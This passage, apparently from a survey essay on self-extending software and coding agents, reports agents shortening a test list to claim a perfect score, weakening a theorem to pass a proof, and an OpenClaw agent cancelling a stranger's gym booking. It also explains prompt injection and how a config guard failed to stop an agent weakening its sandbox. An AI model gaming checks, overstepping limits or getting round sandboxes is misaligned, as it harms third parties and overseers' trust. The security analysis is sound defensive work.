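The team also enforces many rules by machine, mostly with linters, which are programs that check code for violations without running it. Under the strictest rule, each part of the product has six layers, from basic data types to the user interface, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. For instance, payment logic cannot depend on the button a customer clicks. Other linters check names, file sizes, log formats and some reliability requirements, and separate automatic checks confirm that the documentation is current. The team put repair instructions in the linters' error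 messages, so an agent that breaks a rule immediately sees how to fix it.

Most of these rules are about how the code is organized, not what it does. A linter could confirm that a bill-splitting function is in the right layer but still miss the lost cent. To check behaviour, the team uses tests and has agents operate the application. An agent can reproduce a reported bug, record a video of it, fix the code and record a second video of the working version.

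Very few checks can block a merge, and the team often reruns a test that fails intermittently instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo reasons that waiting would set the team back more than correcting mistakes afterwards, and admits that this approach would be irresponsible for a team with a lower output. The argument is also much easier to accept for an internal product than for StrongDM's permissions software, where a brief mistake could give the wrong person access.

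The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code. They have since written down their standards and set background agents to look for violations and propose small fixes. Lopopolo says nobody yet knows how coherent the design of such a codebase will remain over several years.

### EvoX Genesis and its compiler

The most detailed evidence for automated acceptance comes from researchers at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University. *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoX Genesis, a system in which hundreds of short-lived agents build one program. Each agent starts from the latest accepted version of the project and is responsible for one folder. It works on a separate copy, where it can read the whole project but change only its own folder. Manager agents divide a task among agents in subfolders, and executor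 agents write and test the code.

When an agent finishes, it hands its change and a report to the agent that assigned the task, and its conversation is then deleted. The assigning agent examines compiler messages and regression tests, and checks whether the change stays within its folder and works with the rest of the program. The project moves to a new version only if that agent accepts the change, but the agents can record what they learned from a rejected one. Later agents rely on the code, the tests and a note in each folder that explains what the folder's code must provide to the rest of the program.

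In August 2026 the researchers used Genesis to build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. People wrote the specification, chose the outside test suites, set limits on the agents and started each of the two phases. They supplied no compiler code and forbade the agents to translate or link existing compilers' code. Just over 1,000 agents produced 248,989 lines in 123.4 hours. Of these, 219,676 were in the programming language Rust, and most of the rest were documentation and tests. The model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost $44.38 to use. An earlier compiler that Genesis built with a different model, GLM 5.2, cost $763.

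| Test suite | Result | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| c-testsuite | 220 of 220 | Existing collection of C tests |
| LLVM test programs | 32 of 36 | The other four involve non-standard extensions to C |
| Csmith | 93 of 100 | Randomly generated programs; the other seven also timed out with an established compiler |
| LZ4 | 8 of 8 | Essential checks on a compression program |
| SQLite | 2 of 2 | Builds a database program and runs fixed queries, but not SQLite's own test suite |
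| Unit tests | 2,904 passed | The project's own tests of small parts; one deliberately skipped |
| Internal cases | 106 of 106 | Includes 20 programs that the compiler should reject |

The most revealing result comes from Csmith, which generates random C programs. The agents compiled each program with their own compiler and with Clang, an established one, then compared the outputs. At first 61 of the 100 programs passed, 29 did not compile, four timed out with both compilers and six ran but gave the wrong output. Wrong output is the worst of these failures, because a programmer might never suspect the compiler. The agents' repairs raised the number of passes to 93 and fixed all six wrong outputs, and a later version of the compiler still passed the same 93. But Huang and colleagues used the same 100 programs every time. The final score shows that the agents fixed the faults they knew about,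 and 100 new programs would better indicate how many remain.

Osmani (2026) argues in *Software Factories, Light and Dark* that agents should work without human review only when the check on their work is easy to run, frequent and hard to fake. A C compiler meets these conditions better than almost any other software, because the language has a published standard, decades of work have produced large test suites, and Clang can supply the expected output for any number of random programs. Nothing similar exists for the Netflix viewer who wants to know what people nearby are watching. Nobody has built that feature before, so there is no earlier version to compare it with, and the viewer's request may be the only specification.

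The other Genesis projects show how much the choice of check matters. Agents rewrote part of MESA, a program for modelling stars, in Rust for $10.64. The check was to compare the new code with the original program, and on six test calculations the two agreed exactly or to within a few parts per billion. Agents also wrote a program that draws 3D graphics in a web browser. It passed 2,017 of the 2,019 pages in the official test suites but still had faults that a user could see. When Huang and colleagues compared its pictures of complete scenes with reference images, only 16 of 38 pages made with one graphics library and 13 of 16 scenes made with another met their criteria.

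In a further experiment, new agents took over the earlier GLM compiler and were told to finish it and reach a 100% pass rate. One team passed all 1,820 LLVM tests on its list, but the list had originally contained 1,870. The project's notes give reasons for the 50 removals, such as that a test was for another type of processor or used a feature the compiler did not support. Even if all 50 counted as failures, the score would be 97.3%, so the compiler was good either way. Still, the agents that had to pass the tests could also shorten the list. StrongDM tries to prevent this by keeping scenarios outside the codebase.

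### Defect rates and later reports

StrongDM, OpenAI and the Genesis researchers are all describing systems they built themselves. McCarthy publishes no defect rate or satisfaction score. Lopopolo says his team's product breaks and the team gets it fixed, but not how often. To judge either project, an outsider would need to know at least how many faults users found and how many merged changes the team later had to undo. Huang and colleagues are much more open. They report failed tests and regressions, including a revision of the graphics program that repaired 39 test pages and broke five others, and they identify the exact code version behind each result. But they ran each experiment only once, and they counted failed tests rather than faults that people found while using the software.

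Later reports on OpenAI's team are mostly about its speed. Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires* reports a billion tokens a day (tokens are the small pieces of text that models process) and no human review. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026) says that new engineers made the team faster within two weeks. The 70 pull requests (PRs) a week in its title is about the same rate as in the first five months.

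The security company Delinea completed its purchase of StrongDM on 5 March 2026 (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). That was only a month after McCarthy's essay, so the sale tells us little about how well the unread code has lasted. By May, the guide on navan.dev recommended a less absolute rule, under which obvious changes go through automatically and risky ones wait for a person. It also advised teams to start with a single narrow task, such as updating outdated libraries, and to let agents report that no change is needed. Otherwise, an agent that cannot find the reported bug may invent one and fix that.

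One company says it gave up this approach. In *Harness Engineering is not Enough*, Horthy (2026) says that his firm, HumanLayer, stopped reading its agents' code in July 2025. Eventually the agents met a problem they could not solve, and with the site down, he had to search for the cause in code that nobody had read for three months. The firm now has people review code again and plan the design of larger changes in advance. Horthy blames model training, which rewards code that passes tests and does not penalize code that will be hard to change later.

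Horthy's firm, HumanLayer, sells help with coding agents, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. He also admits that he cannot prove models are still poor at keeping code maintainable. HumanLayer and StrongDM's team both started in July 2025 with access to the same models, so the models alone are unlikely to explain why only one gave up. Differences in their products and checks may have mattered more.

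Few companies have dropped human code review entirely, as StrongDM has. In *Can software factories actually work?* (August 2026), the software company PostHog counted only a few that had written publicly about doing so. Agents write about 70% of PostHog's pull requests, and its staff still skim at least 80% of those.

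## The case for extending software only around a fixed core

Adding tests would not have stopped the Genesis agents from shortening their test list, because they could have removed the new tests too. Some engineers would therefore split a program into a core its agents cannot change and extensions they can write freely. The core holds whatever the rest depends on, such as the loop that runs the agents, the limits on what they may access, the procedure for accepting new code and the means of removing it.

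A fault in the core can do much more damage than a fault in an extension. If a bill-splitting function loses a cent, the user can delete it and everything else still works. But the user may have to reinstall the whole program if an agent breaks the code that deletes functions. A person can also read all of a small core, while the extensions soon become too long to read in full.

A fixed core can prevent some conflicts between extensions. For example, if only the core writes to the expense file, it can reject any entry that lacks a currency. But such checks make the core larger, and users cannot change its rules just by asking. A fixed core also does not make an extension correct, so the bill-splitter would still lose its cent.

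### Pi's small core

Pi, an open-source coding agent created by Zechner, is a well-known example of the approach. *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (Zechner, 2025) describes a core with four tools: read a file, write a file, edit a file and run a command. The tool descriptions and the agent's standing instructions take up fewer than 1,000 tokens. By comparison, one popular add-on for controlling a web browser adds 13,700 tokens of descriptions for its 21 tools, even in sessions that never use them. Pi's instructions also give the location of its documentation, so the agent can look up how to extend the program it runs in.

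Most other features are extensions, and the agent can write them. In *Pi*, Ronacher (2026) lists several that his agent wrote to his specifications, including a to-do list, a code-review command and a browser for recently changed files. When he wants a new feature, he asks the agent for it, sometimes pointing it to another person's extension as a model.

The agent writes the extension in the programming language TypeScript, and Pi reloads its extensions without a restart. The agent then tries the new feature, reads any errors, edits the code and reloads again until the feature works. Pi's *Extensions* says that a reload shuts down the old extensions and loads a new set. This is cleaner than the Python command in SelfEvolve, which can leave other parts of a program using the old code.

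An extension loses whatever it holds in memory when Pi replaces it, so it has to save anything important to disk. Ronacher's to-do extension keeps its items in text files, so the agent can rewrite the extension without losing them. Extensions can also store data in the session record and hide it from the model if necessary. Sessions can branch, so Ronacher can repair a broken tool in a side conversation and then return to his main task.

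Pi has no separate validator. The agent decides when its extension works, and the user finds out whether it does by using it. That may be enough for a programmer who notices when a to-do item disappears, but it is a weaker check than SelfEvolve's two rounds of tests. In a later talk, summarized by AI Engineer (2026), Zechner argued for limited tasks for agents, careful review and human ownership of the code.

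Pi's core is fixed only in the sense that the agent can extend Pi without changing the core. Pi's maintainers still change it. Zechner wrote in 2025 that Pi would never support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, and Ronacher said in January 2026 that the omission was deliberate, but Pi now has built-in MCP support.

Pi also does not stop an agent from altering the core. The agent's commands run with the user's permissions, so if the user's account can change Pi's program files, the agent can too. Even without changing those files, extensions can replace the agent's entire instructions, switch tools on and off, and block individual actions. One of Pi's sample extensions asks the user to confirm risky commands, but an agent that can write to the extensions folder could remove that extension.

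### OpenClaw and its own source code

OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people message through apps such as WhatsApp, uses Pi's components but does not keep the core fixed. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, says in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw* that he made the agent aware of its source code, its documentation and the scaffold it runs in. When users disliked something, they could ask the agent to change its own software. Steinberger says he hardly planned this. He had been debugging OpenClaw by asking the agent what error it saw and telling it to find the cause in the source code.

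Agents also rewrite much of OpenClaw's scaffold, which consists of plain text files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes several of these agents, run by a group at Northeastern University. The agents set up their own email, and when a restart deleted files that the browser needed, they reinstalled the files and wrote a startup script to prevent a repeat. An agent can edit any of its scaffold files, including the operating manual that contains its safety rules, so those rules can guide the agent but cannot serve as a fixed limit.

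Editing the main program is less routine. In *Making OpenClaw Self-Aware*, lispmeister (2026) points out that OpenClaw readily changes its settings, memory and skills (text files of instructions for particular jobs, often with scripts) but has no robust built-in process for rewriting its core. He suggests giving the source code to a second agent with its own workspace. That agent would test each change and propose it for a person to merge. Eidhof describes building something similar on Pi in *Self-Forking Agents*. When he tells his agent over a chat app to improve itself, it copies its code, changes and checks the copy, and opens a pull request. In both designs, the running program stays the same until someone accepts the proposed change.

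### Tools written for a single task

Agents can benefit from extending themselves even if the extensions last only a few minutes. Xia, Wang and colleagues tested this in *LIVE-SWE-AGENT* (November 2025) on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. They started with a scaffold of about 100 lines whose only tool ran commands. They left its loop unchanged and added instructions on how to write tools, plus a reminder after every step to consider whether a new tool would help. Each new tool was a script that the agent saved and ran.

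One such script replaced text in a file and warned the agent if the text was missing. The standard command for this job, sed, reports success even when it finds nothing to replace, so an agent may believe it has fixed a bug when the file is unchanged. Another script displayed library catalogue records in readable form, which was useful for hardly anything beyond one project.

| Model | Solved without self-made tools | Solved with them | Cost per problem, without and with |
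|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04, $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28, $0.27 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56, $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46, $0.48 |

All four models improved with self-made tools, each solving between 16 and 24 more of the 500 problems. Xia and colleagues made one attempt at each problem and used earlier published results for the scores without self-made tools. Chance could account for part of any single gain, but it is less likely to explain all four.

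The tools may not account for all of the improvement. On 50 of the problems, Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 31 without making tools, 32 when its instructions covered tool-making, and 38 when it also received the reminder after each step. It wrote almost as many tools without the reminder (2.9 per problem) as with it (3.3). The reminder may therefore have helped partly by making the model pause to reflect, but Xia and colleagues did not test a reminder that left out tools.

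Weak models can do much worse when they are allowed to make their own tools. GPT-5-Nano solved 44% of the same 50 problems without self-made tools and 14% with them, because it misunderstood what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop.

The best current models have largely solved the coding benchmarks that were hard in 2025, so self-made tools now have little room to raise scores on this one. The experiment still shows that an agent can do better by making its own tools while its scaffold stays fixed, without the long search required by systems that rewrite their scaffolds to score higher. Each set of tools lasted for only one task, so a faulty tool could not affect the next task. Xia and colleagues hope to save useful tools for later use, which would require deciding which tools to trust.

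### Making the boundary real

Zechner doubts that a coding agent can enforce limits on its own actions. Pi never asks for permission before running a command, and he dismisses most such measures in other agents as "security theater". An agent that can read private data, run code and reach the network has too many ways around them. Pi's safety guide likewise warns that neither watching the agent nor reviewing its changes creates a security boundary. Anyone who wants to keep the core fixed therefore needs controls outside the agent.

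The usual way to restrict what code can reach is a sandbox. Pi's guide recommends running the entire program in a container, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, or in a virtual machine, which simulates a separate computer. It also describes a weaker setup where only the built-in tools run inside the sandbox, while Pi and its other extensions stay outside. A separate process with a time limit, like SelfEvolve's sandbox, is not enough if it has the user's full permissions, because it can still read the user's files.

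NVIDIA offers a version of Pi with a stricter boundary. Pi runs under an account with few privileges, and the operating system lets it write only to its workspace, Pi's folder inside that workspace, a temporary folder and a standard device that discards all data. The program files are in a protected image, so an agent can add to its workspace but cannot change the program files. Pi does not start unless the startup procedure confirms that the restrictions are in place.

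A sandbox protects only what stays outside it. If the user gives an agent in a container the password to an email account, an extension in the same container may be able to send email. Each extension should therefore have as few permissions as possible. The Beijing weather function needs to contact one web service and does not need to read the user's files. Pi's guide advises users to keep passwords and access keys outside the sandbox when possible, and otherwise to use keys that expire soon and work only for a narrow purpose.

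Versioning makes an extension replaceable. Users can pin a shared Pi extension to an exact version so that later updates do not change it. According to Pi's guide to packages, they can also load an extension package for one session without adding it to their settings. Extensions that an agent writes itself need a similar history, and ordinary version control provides one if someone saves the old version before the agent overwrites it.

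Companies often limit the harm from a faulty update by releasing it to a few users first. OpenClaw offers development and stable channels, so people can choose how early they receive new code. A trial has to be fairly large to reveal rare faults. If a function fails once in 1,000 runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The chance is about 39% after 500 runs and reaches 95% after about 3,000.

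This method suits a shared program better than one that writes functions for individuals. If the Netflix viewer's new feature exists only for her, there is no smaller group to try it on first. The program could instead test the feature on a copy of her data, or show her what the feature would do before running it.

### What rollback cannot undo

Rollback, which means returning to an earlier version after a change goes wrong, is easy for code but harder for data. Suppose an agent adds a currency column to the expense file and the user later restores the old recorder, which may misread the new column. Restoring last week's copy of the file as well would fix this but lose every expense recorded since then.

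Rollback also cannot undo some of what an extension has already done. If an extension deletes photographs that have no backup, reinstalling the previous version does not bring them back. Someone who has received an email can still read it, and a stolen password still works until its owner changes it. OpenClaw keeps old versions of itself for rollback, and according to its *Tool and agent permissions*, only the owner can have them permanently removed.

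In a case from August 2026, an OpenClaw agent reported finding that a gym's booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation (Willison, 2026, *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*). The agent said it had cancelled the reservation of the first person on the waiting list, which moved its own user from fourth place to third. Deleting the agent's code would not restore the other person's place.

Such actions are therefore good candidates for the core. The core could hold outgoing messages for a few minutes, move deleted files to a recoverable folder, or require confirmation for anything that affects another person. Extensions would have to request these actions from the core, and the sandbox would have to block every other way of performing them.

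### Hostile extensions and hidden instructions

Critics of the fixed core argue that an attacker could steal the user's data without changing the core. A Pi extension runs inside Pi with the same permissions, so it can read the user's files, passwords and past conversations. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, rates malicious code in OpenClaw skills as a critical threat for the same reason.

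An attacker may be able to use prompt injection instead of persuading someone to install an extension. The attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The danger normally ends with the session, but lispmeister warns that an agent that can rewrite and rebuild its own program could turn one malicious message into a permanent backdoor. Extensions carry the same risk if the program loads them every time it starts.

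Pi asks whether the user trusts a project folder before loading most settings or extensions from it. This prevents a downloaded project from silently running its own extensions. But even if the user says no, Pi still reads certain instruction files in the folder unless the user has turned that feature off. Hidden instructions in those files could lead the agent to write the extension that the user refused to load.

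An OpenClaw vulnerability from 2026 shows how a boundary inside a program can fail. OpenClaw let its agent change some settings but had a guard to protect the sensitive ones. According to GitLab's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (April 2026), the guard missed several, including the sandbox rules and the setting that enables plug-ins. Hidden instructions could have led a model to weaken its own sandbox permanently. The severity was medium because an attacker first had to influence a model with access to a tool reserved for the owner.

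A second vulnerability, published in May, arose because people maintained a list of forbidden settings by hand. OpenClaw gained new settings faster than people updated the list, so the agent could change sensitive settings that were missing from it, according to GitLab's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026). OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* mentions settings that control how commands run and where login details go. Neither advisory describes an actual attack.

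A list of permitted settings would have been safer, because any new setting stays locked until someone decides to allow it. OpenClaw has since gone further and no longer lets the agent write settings through the tool at all, although the agent can still read them and start an update at the owner's request. An agent with unrestricted access to the computer could presumably still edit the settings file directly, and according to OpenClaw's documentation, commands on a trusted owner's computer run without approval by default. The change is therefore most useful with a sandbox.

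OpenClaw's other defences mostly address where code and messages come from. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and do not process the message. Pairing does not help when the owner asks the agent to read a stranger's email, so OpenClaw also marks outside material as untrusted before the model reads it. A scanner checks skills' code line by line for dangerous commands. It can catch crude attacks, but many useful skills need the same commands, and a skill can also do harm through plain English instructions.

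Shared software also needs protection on its way to the user. When Steinberger renamed the project in early 2026, strangers took the old account names within seconds and used them to distribute malware. The foundation that now runs OpenClaw signs every release so users can check where a copy came from. But a signature cannot show that the code is harmless, and keeping an extension at one version does not help if that version was already malicious.

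The effects of a malicious extension may also stay in the agent's memory after the extension is removed. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* found that OpenClaw stored the user's commands, web pages and the output of third-party skills in the same way, without marking which to trust. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, but the problem is easy to see, since a note planted by a skill could look like the user's own wish long after the skill was gone. NVIDIA's version of Pi is more selective about what it restores. As NVIDIA describes it, restoring a snapshot brings back past sessions and prompts, but the system rebuilds tools and executable files or leaves them out. This makes it harder for a malicious program to return, but hidden instructions in an old conversation still could.

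Supporters of a fixed core can reply that these cases call for a stricter boundary and do not refute the idea. If the operating system restricts a weather extension to one web service, the extension cannot read the user's email even if it is hostile. Many useful requests need more access, however. Someone who wants an assistant to sort her email has to let it read messages from strangers, and probably move or delete them. The boundary can still protect the rest of her computer, but not the inbox.

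### Approving a range of changes in advance

Medical regulators have also had to decide how much a product may change without a new review. Normally, a medical device manufacturer needs clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before significantly changing a device. A 2022 law gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again for each one.

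The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, finalized in December 2024, recommends that a plan for future changes have three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second sets out how it will develop, test and release them, including the results that a new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. For example, a company whose software finds tumours on scans might get approval to retrain it on scans from additional brands of scanner, provided that its accuracy on agreed test data stays above a set level. The company would need to file a new application to make the software look for a different disease.

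Nobody can write such a specific list for a self-extending program, because nobody knows what its users will ask for. But its owner could approve a range of permissions in advance. Any function that only reads the expense records and displays a result might go live automatically, while one that sends data elsewhere or deletes records would need a separate decision. A sandbox can enforce these limits without any analysis of the code, but it doesn't check whether the displayed total is right. The FDA's plans address correctness with test data and pass marks agreed beforehand, and a user who has just thought of a new function seldom has either.

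## The case for proof before a change is accepted

Even with agreed test data and pass marks, a validator checks only a sample of what a program will do. If it tests the bill-splitter only on bills that divide evenly, for example, it will miss the lost cent. Some computer scientists therefore want self-modifying programs to accept only changes that come with a mathematical proof covering every input.

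### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) takes this idea to its limit. It describes a theoretical machine that runs an ordinary problem-solving program alongside a proof searcher. For each possible rewrite of the machine's code, the searcher tries to prove that switching now would bring more expected reward over the rest of the machine's life than keeping the current code. The proofs start from axioms (statements assumed without proof) that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, how the environment may respond and what earns a reward. Once the searcher finds a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the machine's code, including the proof searcher.

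If the machine leaves its code as it is, it keeps searching and might find a better rewrite later. A proof that switching now is better has to take those later rewrites into account, so it also shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent. The machine can even change its definition of reward, but only if it proves that the new definition is better by the standards of the old one.

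Nobody has built a Gödel machine that does useful work, although Ren and colleagues mention a 2012 attempt to implement one. The search for a proof alone could take far too long. Schmidhuber's method runs many small proof-writing programs and gives more time to those with a higher initial probability. The total search time is roughly the successful program's running time divided by its initial probability. In a language with ten equally likely instructions, a 20-instruction program has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. At a billion steps a second, the search would take more than 3,000 years for each step in the successful program's run.

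A language model could shorten the search by guessing promising proofs, but it could not supply the axioms. Before adding the Beijing weather function, a Gödel machine would have to prove that the addition raises its expected reward. That proof requires axioms about what the user will ask next and how she will react to the answers, and nobody knows how to write those. Whatever its axioms, the machine would also have to ignore some real improvements because it could not prove them. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

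### Proving that code meets its specification

Formal verification proves only that the code meets its specification, not that the change is worth making. A formal specification usually has a precondition, which limits the inputs the function may receive, and a postcondition, which the output must satisfy.

For the bill-splitter, the precondition could be that the bill is T cents, with T at least zero, and the group has n people, with n at least one. The postcondition can combine the two properties from the earlier tests, that the shares sum to the total and that no two differ by more than a cent. Without the second property, a verifier would accept shares of 100, 0 and 0.

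Even these two conditions are not enough. A program that returns a single share of 100.00 for three people satisfies both, because that share equals the total and there is no other share to compare it with. The specification must also require exactly n shares, each in whole cents. It then determines everything except who pays any extra cents.

A correct program can divide T by n to get a quotient q and a remainder r, then charge the first r people q + 1 cents and the others q cents. The proof that the shares sum to the total is one line:

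r(q + 1) + (n − r)q = nq + r = T

The other conditions are easy to check, since there are n shares and each is either q or q + 1. This argument covers every possible bill and group size. If the program adds up the shares in a loop, the proof also needs a loop invariant, a statement that stays true after every pass. Here the invariant is that the first i shares sum to iq plus the smaller of i and r.

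Several tools can check such proofs. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for the language Rust. Both pass most of the reasoning to an automatic solver, and the programmer adds invariants and other hints where the solver gets stuck. In Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, people, models or automatic tools write the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

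People sometimes cite Rice's theorem as evidence that such checking cannot work. Under the theorem, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what programs compute and some programs have it while others don't. To see why, take any program P and write a bill-splitter that first runs P, ignores the result and then splits the bill correctly. This bill-splitter meets its specification only if P finishes. A procedure that could judge every bill-splitter could therefore decide whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do that.

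The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but particular programs can still have proofs, as the one above does. A validator can accept code that comes with a valid proof and reject everything else, though this means rejecting some correct programs. Because the generator writes the code, it can also use a design that is easy to prove correct. Schmidhuber adds that the infinite classes of functions in Rice's theorem matter little to a machine that will face a limited number of events in its lifetime.

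### Why proof is becoming practical

Until recently, the main obstacle to proof was cost. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, cites seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a proof of correctness. Proving its 8,700 lines of C correct took 20 person-years, or about half a day per line, and 200,000 lines of proof. For most software, bugs cost less than such a proof would. Kleppmann expects language models to make proofs cheap enough for ordinary software. He considers proof-writing one of the best uses for them, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

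Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, also argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that an agent can fit its code to any fixed set of tests, whereas a proof covers all inputs. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark uses the term "vericoding" for a process in which a person writes the specification, an AI system writes the code and the proof, and a small program checks whether the proof is valid.

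Models have improved quickly at this. When DafnyBench, a set of 782 Dafny programs, came out, the best published result was 68%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). In June 2026, *AxDafny* (2026) reported 92.7% with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a larger benchmark from 2025, at least one of the models tested solved 82.2% of the tasks in Dafny but only 44.3% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

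In May 2026 Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, tested ten models on 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust. The median problem had 33 lines of code, 26 lines of specification and 94 lines of proof. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best overall:

| Task, with one attempt per problem | GPT-5.5's success rate |
|---|---|
| Write the code from a description | 97.51% |
| Write the specification from a description | 57.16% |
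| Write the proof, given the specification and code | 13.82% |
| Write all three from a description | 6.76% |

By October, writing proofs was no longer the bottleneck. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the VeriContest benchmark's programs and specifications into Lean, which turned 1,007 problems into 1,325 theorems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

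Part of the improvement came from the set-up. The agents could submit each proof up to 40 times and run Lean without limit between submissions, while GPT-5.5 had one attempt. But Serbanuta and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest proofs, and it solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. The Verus proofs were already public, so the model may have seen some of them in training, but no Lean proofs of these theorems existed.

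These are still contest problems, in which a function receives an input and returns an output, whereas a weather function also depends on an outside service that may change or fail. The agents also received ready-made specifications. Serbanuta and colleagues say they do not yet know how well the results will carry over to their customers' software, for which someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

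In a self-extending program, spending a few minutes and about a dollar on a verified function would be reasonable if someone will use it for years, but not if it answers a single question. Verification could also help when agents rewrite code. If other functions rely only on what the bill-splitter's specification guarantees, an agent can replace the bill-splitter with any version that meets that specification without breaking them.

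### What a proof still leaves to trust

A user of verified code has to trust the proof checker, but not the agent that wrote the proof. De Moura recommends a checker kernel of a few thousand lines, small enough for people to audit completely. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), independent programmers have written other kernels for Lean, and if two kernels give different results for the same proof, the difference can expose a bug that using either one alone would miss.

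Even small checkers have bugs. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs within a week, each of which let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, true or false. Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes. The other was discovered after Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Lean's developers fixed that bug an hour after receiving a report, according to a postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. In September Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another bug, which made Lean display a very short false proof of the theorem as checked.

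An honest mistake is unlikely to trigger bugs like the two in the kernel, because exploiting them takes specially crafted code. But an agent that shortens a test list to get a perfect score might also exploit a faulty checker, so it is safer to run the checker separately from the agent and to use more than one kernel. The Lean project acknowledges that even these precautions may fail. Kumar built one proof that exploited both the second kernel bug and an unrelated bug in an independent checker.

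Agents could also cheat by changing the theorem or assuming what they had to prove. Serbanuta and colleagues prevented this by rejecting any proof that altered the theorem's text or used an axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones.

Other software that the program depends on can fail too. De Moura reports that Claude converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original. A programmer then tested the verified version with many unusual inputs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, explains that these tests exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that Lean programs need in order to run. The proof did not cover the runtime.

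A proof of correct output also does not guarantee that a program is fast enough to use. On 100 medium-difficulty contest problems, *AxDafny*'s system produced 52 verified programs, but only six passed the contest's own tests. Of the rest, 44 exceeded the time limit and two ran out of memory.

### When the specification is wrong

A proof that code meets its specification is only as useful as the specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the result be zero or more. A function that always returns 0 meets this specification, so a verifier accepts it, even though the right answer for 5, 3 and 7 is 7.

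A high verification rate can therefore mean very little. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier method for writing verified code and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on simple Python problems. The Dafny verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, so for them it had confirmed little more than that the code was well formed and would finish.

Their own system requires every function to refer to a separate specification, but that specification can still be wrong. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs failed hidden tests, though errors in translation or in the tests could explain some of these failures. A more direct check compared specifications with the benchmark's own requirements for 1,316 programs that were verified and had passed the hidden tests. Only 535 passed this check. The other programs may well have been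 correct, but their proofs did not establish what the problem asked for.

Experts make such mistakes too. After people had reviewed the VeriContest specifications, Xie and colleagues found 60 postconditions that accepted wrong answers. In one problem, the program must find the first and last positions of a number in a list, but the specification allowed −9 and −8. They found these errors by turning each postcondition into a small program and running it on deliberately wrong outputs. The same method would have improved the bill-splitter's specification, because anyone can see, without reading any logic, that 100, 0 and 0 is not an equal split.

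As another safeguard, De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. For the bill, that program could deal out the cents one at a time around the table until none are left. The agent would then write a faster version and prove that the two always give the same shares.

Someone still has to read the theorem, because an agent can make a proof easier by weakening the theorem. Claude's proof for zlib applies only to inputs smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes), a limit that was not in the plain-language requirement (AI Engineer, 2026). According to de Moura, the model added the limit to get the proof to work.

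### When a wish has no specification

Many requests have no complete specification. The Netflix viewer's request for what people nearby are watching, for instance, depends on what she means by "nearby". Working out what users mean is a separate problem that a proof cannot solve.

But some requirements apply to almost any function, whatever the user asks for. A weather function should contact only its weather service and report an outage instead of crashing. An expense report should never delete a record. Experts could write these rules once, keep them in the fixed core and require every new function to come with a proof that it obeys them. Meijer (2026), in *Return of the Theorem*, would similarly let no agent's action run until a formal check had shown it to be safe. Cai and colleagues also plan to investigate formal methods for safety-critical uses of their prototype, which so far relies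 on a vote among candidate programs.

Requiring proof before a change is accepted would prevent some kinds of harm, but a function could satisfy every rule and still give the wrong forecast. Tests or a person would have to catch that error.

### Accepting changes on statistical evidence

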